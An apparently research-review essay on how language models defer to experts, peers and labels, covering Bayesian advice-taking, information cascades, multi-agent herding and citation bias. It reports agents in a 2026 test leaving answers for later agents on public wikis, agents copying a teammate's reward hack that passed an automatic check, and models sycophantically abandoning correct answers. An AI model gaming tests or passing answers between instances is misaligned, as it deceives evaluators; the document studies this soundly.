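The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published another argument for majorities in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 68% in a group of five and about 98% in a group of 101. The 65% is lower than the 77% in the table because it includes cases where the three voters split two to one. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority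 of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that a simple majority vote is the best rule when all the voters are equally accurate. When they aren't, each vote should be weighted in proportion to the logarithm of a/(1 − a), where a is the voter's accuracy. A vote from a source that is right 80% of the time is then worth about 3.4 votes from sources that are right 60% of the time. The ideal rule therefore depends on both how expert the sources are and how many agree.

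### How can a novice choose between experts?

In practice, nobody supplies these percentages. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence:

- The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's.
- How many other experts agree with each of them.
- What other experts think of them, including the qualifications they hold.
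- Their interests and biases.
- Their track records.

Novices usually can't check an expert's arguments, and a practised debater can seem better informed than a real authority. A whole field can also share a bias. Conflicts of interest are often easier to discover than flaws in an argument. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

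Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't judge a prediction of an eclipse on a certain day a century from now, but anyone who is there on the day can see whether it was right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't.

Counting experts is less dependable, and Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why. Suppose expert X believes a claim and we learn that Y does too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds of the claim by

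P(Y agrees, if X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, if X believes it and it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y repeats 80% of what X says regardless of whether it is true. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right, for example because Y checks X's reasons. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group of followers. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

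In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's proof isn't true in general. Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige suggests a possible exception. If apprentices are good at choosing whom to follow, a crowd of them around one archer is evidence of the archer's skill, even if they only repeat what the archer says.

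*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree, by judging the issue itself or by judging the experts. Goldman's novice has to judge the experts, but a language model often has another option because the prompt may contain a document that answers the question.

### The break-even rule

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested models in that position. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical research, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. Five models answered every question once. The researchers then asked them to reconsider, using three separate prompts: one with no disagreement, one stating that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and one stating that an assistant specializing in the field had done so. The other assistant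 gave no reasons.

Whether reconsidering helps depends on which answers change. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of those right answers that the model changes, and b the share of wrong answers that it changes. With only two options, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so accuracy changes by

(1 − a)b − ah

Deference raises a model's accuracy only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its accuracy before deferring, b is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and h is the share of its right answers that it abandons. At 90% accuracy, the model must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Out of 100 questions, it starts with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If it abandons 10% of the right answers, or nine, it has to correct nine of the 10 wrong ones to break even.

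None of the five models managed this when the specialist disagreed:

| Model | First answers right | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Ratio (b/h) | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
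| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B changed about 23% of their answers overall, but Claude lost seven times as much accuracy because many more of the answers it changed had been right. How often a model gives in is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it does.

The design makes deference look worse than it would be with a real specialist. The supposed specialist contradicted every answer, so it was right only when the model was wrong, which was 10% to 17% of the time. If a specialist were right 90% of the time and the model 87%, and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about a fifth of the questions, and the specialist would be right on 57% of those. Always following the specialist would then raise the model's accuracy from 87% to 90%.

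Tang and Lin accept that a label can reasonably influence a model if it gives information about reliability. But the models already had the evidence and the specialist added no more, so rereading the excerpt was better than guessing who was right.

### How much harm does the expert label do?

Much of the accuracy loss came from disagreement itself. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy when the other assistant was anonymous, changing 22% of its right answers but only 16% of its wrong ones. Even when nobody disagreed, the five models changed between 3% and 8% of their right answers.

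Four of the five models changed their answers more often when the disagreement was labeled as coming from a specialist than when it was anonymous, by 2.6 to 6.9 percentage points. The label lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for GPT-4o mini and 3.8 points for Llama, and made no clear difference to accuracy for Mistral or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers less often with the label, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher. Tang and Lin suggest that the mention of a specialist may have prompted it to reread the excerpt.

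These prompts also contained varying amounts of filler text, so the label was not the only difference. Tang and Lin then removed the filler and gave both sources the same two-sentence argument. In this test, the label made GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change their answers more often, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. All three also became less accurate, but only GPT-4o mini's drop was too large to be easily explained by chance.

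The effect was smaller in four newer models: Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 points, and no result was statistically significant on its own. Together they averaged 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 3.3.

When the specialist gave only an answer, GPT-5.6 Terra still lost 8.8 points of accuracy and Grok 4.5 lost 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only one of the nine models to pass the break-even test. It was 11 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and its break-even ratio was 8.3. But it changed only seven of 249 answers, four of them from wrong to right, so the 11-fold ratio is very uncertain, and it is safer to conclude that the model rarely gave in.

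Tang and Lin call the specialist label a prestige cue, but it is a competence cue, like "domain expert". The models also responded sensibly when told more about the specialist's reliability. The table shows how often they changed their answers under three descriptions of the specialist.

| Model | Specialist with a good track record | Specialist | Specialist who "may be wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
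| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.2% | 13.6% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.8% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2% | 7.4% | 2.2% |

All five changed in the direction that Bayes' rule implies. The size of the change is harder to judge, because "may be wrong" and "has answered similar questions correctly" don't correspond to any exact accuracy.

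Tang and Lin also tested an "evidence gate", an instruction telling models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. When the specialist gave no argument, the gate cut three models' harmful revisions from 171 to 76, while helpful ones rose slightly, from 39 to 45. The gate therefore made the models more selective, not just less likely to change their answers, though harmful revisions still outnumbered helpful ones.

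The gate worked less well when the specialist gave an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 20.2% of its right answers with the gate and 24.7% without it, and six other models showed no statistically significant improvement. A bad argument may also lead a model to misread the excerpt as supporting it, so telling the model to check the excerpt can have only a limited effect.

### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

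Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, studied the same problem using groups of peers. Four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw six simulated peers' answers without reasons, and answered again. In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Peers' answers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
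|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | – |
| All right | – | 51.5% |

When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the rate at which models abandoned a correct answer rose by 47 points, while a unanimous right answer raised the rate at which they corrected a wrong one by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that seeing an answer without an explanation may be enough to make a model doubt its own but not to help it solve the problem.

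The comparison is also lopsided because the mixed group already favoured the right answer by three votes to one. Making the group unanimously right added only three votes for that answer, while making it unanimously wrong removed three votes for the right answer and added at least five for a wrong one. The difference between the final rates, 63% and 52%, is probably a fairer measure, and it is much smaller.

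Those two rates also give a rough estimate of how often such a group must be right for the average model to gain accuracy by listening to it, which is about 55% of disagreements if either the model or the group is right in each one. The figure ranges from 49% for Qwen2.5 7B, which nearly always gave in, to 79% for Gemma 2 9B, which seldom switched to a group's correct answer. A group that is usually right on the disputed questions would therefore help most of these models despite the asymmetry.

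Some peers had labels such as "team leader" or "research director", which indicate rank more than skill. In mixed groups, labelling one peer this way raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered helpful revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. When Qu and colleagues increased the number of labelled peers from one to five in another test, models became about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to those peers' answer when it was right and 28 points more likely when it was wrong.

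This similarity suggests that the models could not tell good endorsements from bad ones. But it isn't clear evidence of deference to rank. The unlabelled peers always gave the opposite answer, so adding labelled peers also turned a minority of one into a majority of five.

In tests by Qu and colleagues, two common remedies reduced both harmful and helpful revision. When models were asked to reason step by step, a unanimous wrong group misled them 36.5% of the time instead of 63.9%, but the models also accepted fewer corrections. Asking them to reflect before finalizing their answer cut harmful revision to 41.2% and helpful revision from 52.7% to 33.4%. After reflecting, models mostly returned to their first answer, whether or not it was right.

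Seeing a different answer may influence models more than who it comes from. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), three models gave up 51 correct answers after receiving a wrong answer from a supposed teammate, and in 49 of those cases they adopted the teammate's answer. Calling the source a tool, or not labelling it at all, made no significant difference, although some of these comparisons involved only a few changed answers.

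*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that models also abandon correct answers when the prompt doesn't attribute the opposing claims to anyone. In 95% of those cases, they justified the new answer by its content and didn't mention having reconsidered. Their initial confidence poorly predicted which correct answers they would drop (about 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction), so letting models revise only their less confident answers would still allow many mistakes.

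### How do models compare with an ideal learner?

A model can reasonably switch to a wrong answer if the source seemed reliable, or switch to a right one by luck, so a better test of its judgment is whether its confidence changes by the right amount. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured this by asking models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for the town of Ban Pa Sak. The prompt then gave an answer attributed to another language model and stated that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and chose its answers.

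Researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to each answer and adjusted it to match how often the model was right. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the model should be after receiving advice. For example, if a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%.

In the main experiments, with Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. In the example, a drop that large would leave the model 36% sure of its first answer, so it would wrongly switch. Supporting advice had about 1.1 times the ideal effect. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, usually changed the model's answer if the model had been less than 77% confident.

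Those figures come from prompts that hid the model's first answer. When the prompt showed that answer, the model became more confident in it without any new evidence, and it changed its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time instead of 85%. The two errors roughly cancelled out, leaving the model slightly too confident in its first answer. The same model can therefore seem too easily swayed or too resistant to advice, depending on whether the prompt shows its first answer.

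GPT-4o showed both errors too, whereas a small DeepSeek model didn't follow advice at all. The calculation also assumes the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. But the prompt said both had learned from the same data, so they would probably share some mistakes, and the adviser's agreement should count for less than it does in the calculation.

*Steering the Herd* (2025) also found that models reacted too strongly to evidence against their prior beliefs and too weakly to evidence that supported them. That evidence was private information, not another participant's opinion, so mistaken deference may come partly from a general oversensitivity to contradiction.

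*BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring sycophancy by comparing a model's stated probabilities with those that Bayes' rule would give. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), that work showed that models shift their beliefs too far toward the user's.

The errors also depend on the task. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) estimated the weight models gave to their own private information and to information from others. Models gave their own information more weight than information from people in an investment task (0.85 against 0.71), but less in a medical task (0.57 against 0.66). They gave too much weight to public information when uncertainty was high. They gave information from AIs almost exactly the same weight as information from people.

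People aren't ideal learners either. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that participants relied too much on overconfident advisers and too little on changes in an adviser's confidence, which were good clues to whether the advice was right. But in group tasks, *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that language models followed their peers' answers more closely than people did.

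The most capable recent models can do the arithmetic when a prompt supplies all the numbers, as in Shao and colleagues' puzzles. But the models did not have to defend or abandon an answer of their own in those puzzles, and Kumaran and colleagues found the largest errors when models had to make that choice.

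## What happens when language models copy one another?

The calculations for an ideal learner mostly assume that sources make mistakes independently. That assumption fails when language models use one another's answers as evidence, because one model's mistake can spread to the rest. A bias too small to matter in a single answer can then determine the whole group's answer. This matters in practice because developers increasingly run language models as agents, which carry out tasks and often work in groups.

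### Information cascades

A group can go wrong in this way even if everyone in it reasons perfectly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example in which Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something new. Each has a private clue, which we can suppose is right 60% of the time, and sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them.

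Ann follows her clue. If she adopts and Bob's clue is also favorable, he adopts too. If his clue is unfavorable, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. Carol knows that Ann's clue was favorable and that Bob's probably was, so she should adopt even if her own clue is unfavorable. Others therefore learn nothing about her clue from her choice, and everyone after her is in the same position and also adopts. Economists call this an information cascade, a run of choices in which each person does best to ignore their own information.

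If adopting is the right choice, Ann and Bob both adopt 48% of the time and both reject 28% of the time. In the other 24% of cases they disagree, and the next two people start afresh. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore right in 48 of every 76 cases, or 63%. For clues that are right with probability p, the general formula is

P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

So a crowd of any size is barely more accurate than one person with one clue, and far less accurate than a majority vote among 101 independent people, which would be right 98% of the time.

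Status can make this worse. If everyone knows that Ann's clue is slightly more reliable than the others, Bob should follow her even when his own clue conflicts with hers, and the whole group ends up relying on Ann. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

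In theory, a little new evidence can break a cascade, because Carol's successors know that a hundred identical choices rest on about two clues. But an agent that counted every choice as separate evidence would see overwhelming support. Many language models make this mistake with copied documents, so their cascades may be harder to break.

### Popularity that feeds on itself

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) by adapting the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some "worlds", agents chose independently. In others, they saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and in half of these worlds the most recommended songs also came first in the list.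 For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one independent world and 16 with social influence, using 168,480 agents in all.

Seeing the counts shifted the agents' recommendations away from their independent choices. When the counts appeared alone, the shift was about nine times as large as it was for people in the Music Lab, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. When the counts also set the order of the songs, it was four times as large. For all 13 models, when the songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

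People's choices tended to recover from a bad start. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The language models showed no such trend on average when the songs were listed by popularity.

More capable models deviated less from the human level, and GPT-5 was close to it. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to different songs and could choose how many to try. The agents in each group also all ran on the same model, so their tastes probably varied less than those of a human crowd, even though the researchers gave them different ages, backgrounds and favorite genres.

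The number of contacts who share a post can matter as well as the proportion. In the simulated social network of *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, an agent almost never shared a post when it saw 2 of its 10 contacts share it, but shared it much more often when it saw 20 of its 100 contacts do so. A rule that depends only on the proportion of people who hold a belief, like Henrich and Boyd's, would give the same result in both cases.

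### Agents on a German wiki

All of these agents were in experiments designed to study influence. In May and June 2026, agents began copying one another without anyone having arranged it. OpenAI was testing the agents on timed questions that required figures from public statistics websites. The agents found they could edit a few small German wikis, and used them to leave questions and answers for later agents on the same test. Each agent ran for about an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards.

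De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analyzed the edits of 1,201 usernames. The record includes what was on each page before an edit, so the researchers could compare what an agent wrote with what it could have seen. They studied how agents chose which page to write on, what username to take and how to word a message.

In all three choices, the probability of picking an option was close to its share of what newcomers could see. If 20% of the last 30 usernames contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers put it in theirs. For the other two choices, the researchers fitted straight lines to the responses, where proportional copying would give a slope of 1.

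| Choice | Share measured in | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Page to write on | The last 100 edits | 0.87 |
| Terms coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for round four | The page | 0.94 |
| Capitals, number formats and similar habits | The page | 0.86 |
| Near-synonyms, such as "deadline" or "horizon" | The page | 0.79 |

These results support unbiased rather than conformist transmission. At full strength, Henrich and Boyd's rule would produce an average slope of about 1.2 if the shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. But the researchers fitted only straight lines, and an agent's own habits flatten the response, so they could have missed a weak conformist tendency.

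Prestige also seems to have mattered little. Among pages about equally visible in the list of recent edits, those with a few previous authors attracted newcomers about 2.3 times as often as those with almost none, but pages with fifty authors attracted them no more often than pages with a few. Agents went to recently edited pages, and each new edit moved the page back to the top of the list.

In a simulation, picking recent edits at random was enough to produce a few very popular pages. The simulated agents created a new page 26% of the time, as the real ones did, and otherwise picked one of the last 100 edits at random. At least 20 usernames were drawn to 2.8% of simulated pages, compared with 3.1% of real pages.

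For wording, De Marzo and colleagues used the formula

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is the share of form A in view, μ_A is the probability of writing A after seeing only its rival B, and μ_B is the reverse. An agent that saw only "confirmed" on a page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. For "R4" after seeing only "#4", the figure was 5%.

The formula shows how small habits can matter in a group. If agents keep copying this way, A's share tends towards μ_A / (μ_A + μ_B). If μ_A is 14% and μ_B is 7%, A settles at around 67%, even if the first agents all wrote B. But if both habits are close to zero, as they are for terms invented on the wiki, nothing pulls the group back and the early writers' choice can last. De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone could steer such a group by writing on the right page first.

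The record doesn't show which pages agents read, and agents on the same page were usually doing the same task, so some may have written similar text without copying. The coined terms are the best evidence of copying because agents were unlikely to invent the same ones independently.

These nearly straight lines differ from the steep S-shaped curves that De Marzo and other colleagues found in the laboratory. This may be because the laboratory prompts invited models to count opinions, while agents on the wiki were mostly continuing a page, as in text prediction.

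### A group preference that no single agent shows

A group can also develop a preference that would not show up if its members were tested individually. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five rounds, and the prompt didn't mention a larger group. Even so, with all four models tested, every agent in a group eventually used the same letter.

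With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8% of the time in its first round, which is consistent with no preference. Yet its groups tended to settle on M because of how agents reacted to failed rounds. After an agent played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third round, agents were choosing M 56% of the time overall, and each success with M made the next more likely.

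So the group's preference came from a bias in individual agents that appeared only after certain experiences. Asking each agent for its favorite letter would not have revealed it. In Boyd and Richerson's terms, this is a content bias, because it favors M regardless of which agent plays it. Copying amplified the bias.

The bias also affected how easily a group switched letters. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B, depending on which letter the group had started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on Q switched to M without any added agents.

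*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models play together, the stronger model's convention takes over, because larger models more firmly repeat whatever is most common in their memory. Following the majority is sensible in these games, since the only goal is to match, but it is riskier when some options are better than others.

### Do agents copy whoever does best?

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, studied a task of that kind. Sixteen agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had 15 rounds to search a 101-by-101 grid for the highest payoff. Each saw the past choices and payoffs of three neighbors. The researchers compared the agents with people who had played a similar game and with two programs that used a statistical method, Bayesian optimization, to estimate payoffs across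 the grid. They counted a choice as copying if it fell within three squares of a neighbor's previous choice.

| Players | Rounds with copying | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model, told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| Bayesian programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |

The language models copied more often than people, but their copying was much less strongly associated with high payoffs. He et al. conclude that the models mostly imitated their neighbors' positions, largely regardless of the payoffs. If so, the models had little success bias, even though the prompt included every neighbor's results.

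This evidence is only indirect, because the correlation is between how often an agent copied and how much it earned. It doesn't measure whether the agent chose its most successful neighbor. The copying rate is also hard to interpret once a group has gathered in one place, because an agent that stays where it is then counts as copying. A better test would check which of the three neighbors an agent moves towards when their payoffs differ. In single-answer tests, Shapira and colleagues found that models respond to a source's track record, so a weak success bias here may be specific to this model or task.

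The harm from too little variety at the start was more obvious. With the default prompt, agents chose the exact center of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so they learned nothing new from their neighbors' results. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100. The Bayesian programs did even better while copying about as often as the default agents, so frequent copying was not in itself the problem.

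Agents copy one another's behavior as well as one another's answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94% of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat pass an automatic check, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

### Does status matter inside a group?

The agents in the wiki, naming and search studies had no titles or ranks. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was named "General Public", and the other had one of nine authoritative roles, based on formal position, respect or expertise. The General Public agent spoke first, and the two alternated for 12 turns. The researchers chose a task with no clear right answer, so that the agents wouldn't agree just because one of them was correct.

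They recorded the authority's verdict after its first turn and checked how often the General Public agent agreed with it at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. Averaging their results by type of role gives these increases in agreement between turns 1 and 4, in percentage points, for two collections of texts:

| Basis of authority | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
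|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (judge, foreman, management) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expertise (specialist, expert, attorney) | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

With GPT-4o, roles based on respect, which are the closest to prestige, had the most influence, and roles based on position had the least. Choi and colleagues report a similar pattern for DeepSeek R1, but these averages don't show one. DeepSeek's agents already agreed at least 78% of the time at turn 1, which left less room for differences. For both models, most of the change came by turn 4, and agreement then stayed roughly level.

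A second experiment suggests that the authorities were influential largely because they stuck to their opinions. Choi and colleagues took conversations between two General Public agents and relabeled the second speaker, leaving the words unchanged. On FairEval, two ordinary GPT-4o agents agreed 91% of the time at turn 1 and 99% at turn 4. When the second speaker was labeled a "judge", they agreed 54% and 63% of the time. The label made the second speaker less likely to share the first one's opinion. Some of this may be due to indecision, since GPT-4o often rated both texts equally when it played an authority.

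Choi and colleagues conclude that authoritative agents hold their position, while ordinary agents are willing to change theirs regardless of whom they are talking to. A group could then adopt the position of its highest-ranking member without having a prestige bias, much as a few agents that never changed their letter could convert the others in the naming game.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* found no consistent difference in how often models conformed to a norm based on the rank of the people who stated it. Across eight models, average conformity stayed between 80% and 88%, whether a few people had mentioned the norm casually or senior executives had ordered it.

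Labels had clearer effects in the experiments by Soffer and colleagues. Conformity was 13.3% without labels. It rose to 19.6% when the prompt described the participants who gave the wrong answer as "safety-aligned", and fell to 6.2% when it described them as lacking that credential. Being safety-aligned has little to do with skill at comparing lines or solving logic puzzles, so this looks more like deference to general standing than most results with expert labels do. But models may also treat the label as a sign of honesty, which would be a reason to trust any answer.

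Each model answered only once, so the study can't show whether such influence grows over a conversation. Asking models to reason before answering halved conformity to the unlabeled group, to 6.7%, and made most effects of group membership too small to detect. But when the wrong majority came from another group, a single correct ally from the model's own group still lowered conformity, to 3.9%.

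## How do source status and repetition shape search answers, citations and reviews?

Most experiments on deference use puzzles or invented sources, but people also ask language models to find references, choose between search results and review papers. In these tasks, models favor certain sources, sometimes over better ones. The effect of repetition is less clear, because the audits of chatbots that repeat false claims did not control the number of copies of each claim. Those audits and some studies of AI search tools tested live products, while in the other studies researchers ran the models in simulated tasks.

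### Do models over-cite famous papers?

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, took 166 machine-learning papers, hid the references cited in their introductions, and asked GPT-4 to suggest references. The model had no web search, and the papers had appeared after its training data ended. About 64% of its suggestions were real references. These real references had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers' own references. The gap persisted after the researchers allowed for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

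Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) ran a larger simulation in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, in which GPT-4o suggested 274,951 references for 10,000 papers from the sciences and humanities. Of the suggested references that exist, over 60% were among the 1% most cited in their field and year, more than twice the share among references chosen by humans.

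A paper with 1,000 citations appears in 100 times as many reference lists as one with 10. A model that picked papers in proportion to how often people cite them would therefore favor famous work, and its suggestions would resemble human reference lists. GPT-4o favored famous work more than those lists do, much as a conformist copier picks common options more often than their frequency would predict.

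But famous titles are also easier to reproduce correctly. Only about 43% of GPT-4o's suggested references were real, and if the invented ones replaced obscure papers, counting only the real ones exaggerates the bias. Algaba and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing the real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most-cited human references, and the gap remained.

How strongly models favor highly cited papers also depends on the purpose of the citation. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements, covering 132,913 citations. The papers the models chose had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose. The gap was widest when a model cited a paper to support a claim. It was much smaller when a model cited a paper to disagree with it or improve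 on it, and in those cases two models chose less-cited papers than people did.

People cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7–10% of the time, whereas the models cited the paper's own authors or their collaborators at most 1.6% of the time. Text shows which papers are famous much more clearly than it shows which researchers know each other, so a model could easily learn to favor famous papers without learning to favor a paper's own authors and their collaborators.

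### The same favorites without famous names

Models also tend to cite the same papers when given no sign of status. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, collected 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic, each with 50 to 500 citations. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented author names, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. In each simulated task, a model received 30 randomly chosen papers and wrote a short article citing at most 10.

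Each of the 11 models gave 23% to 30% of its citations to the tenth of papers it cited most, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. These papers were largely the same for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with an average correlation of about 0.7. The models tended to cite papers on core methods more than applied ones. Even the best mixture of models had more than half of the average model's excess concentration over random choice.

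Eight human experts did part of the same task. The most popular tenth of sources received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly what chance would produce on those prompts. This comparison is less reliable than the one between models, because a single expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts alone. Experts with different tastes would also spread their citations more widely than one model does.

The models' preference came mostly from the papers' content. When the researchers paired each title and abstract with a different invented author, year and place in the list, GPT-5 mini's choices followed the text. Rewording the abstracts hardly changed its choices. The model may have learned during training which kinds of paper people cite, or it may apply its own criteria for what is worth citing. In either case, a bias towards highly cited papers may not always be a response to their fame, and hiding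 the authors' names would not remove it.

### Which news outlets do models cite?

For news, the name of the outlet matters more. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, simulated an AI search tool with 1,340 questions about events in 2024. Each prompt contained one article from a left-leaning American outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and five models answered with citations. The researchers scored their choices as

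(L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the numbers of citations to each side. Scores ranged from 5% to 10.6%, which means that left-leaning outlets received about 52% to 55% of the citations. Ordinary search programs, which rank pages by how well they match the question, scored between −3% and 2%.

Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the preference. Swapping the names, so that each article carried the other side's label, nearly reversed it. The models identified an outlet's politics much more accurately from its name (81% to almost 100% correct) than from the article (54% to 64%).

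Dai and colleagues did not match the outlets for readership or accuracy, so the models may have preferred the left-leaning ones because they were better known or more reliable, rather than for their politics.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found a similar pattern in a simulation with 12 models and 3,855 news events. Each model chose among articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets more when they could see the outlets' names, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

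The same study nearly tests whether prestige carries over from one field to another. Khan and colleagues gave models equivalent research papers labeled with different journals and conferences. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision. So the models mostly treated a journal's name as a sign of competence in that journal's own subject. There were exceptions, such as *PNAS*, which covers many sciences and ranked highly in every field.

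How often an outlet appears in training text does not seem to explain how highly models rank it. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Post-training made a difference, since two models built from the same base version of Llama 3.1 8B had markedly different preferences.

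Telling models to be unbiased had little effect in Khan and colleagues' study and sometimes strengthened the preference. In Dai and colleagues' study, it usually made the imbalance worse. Hiding outlets' names works better, but Dai and colleagues warn that it also removes a sign of credibility and could lead a model to cite unreliable sites.

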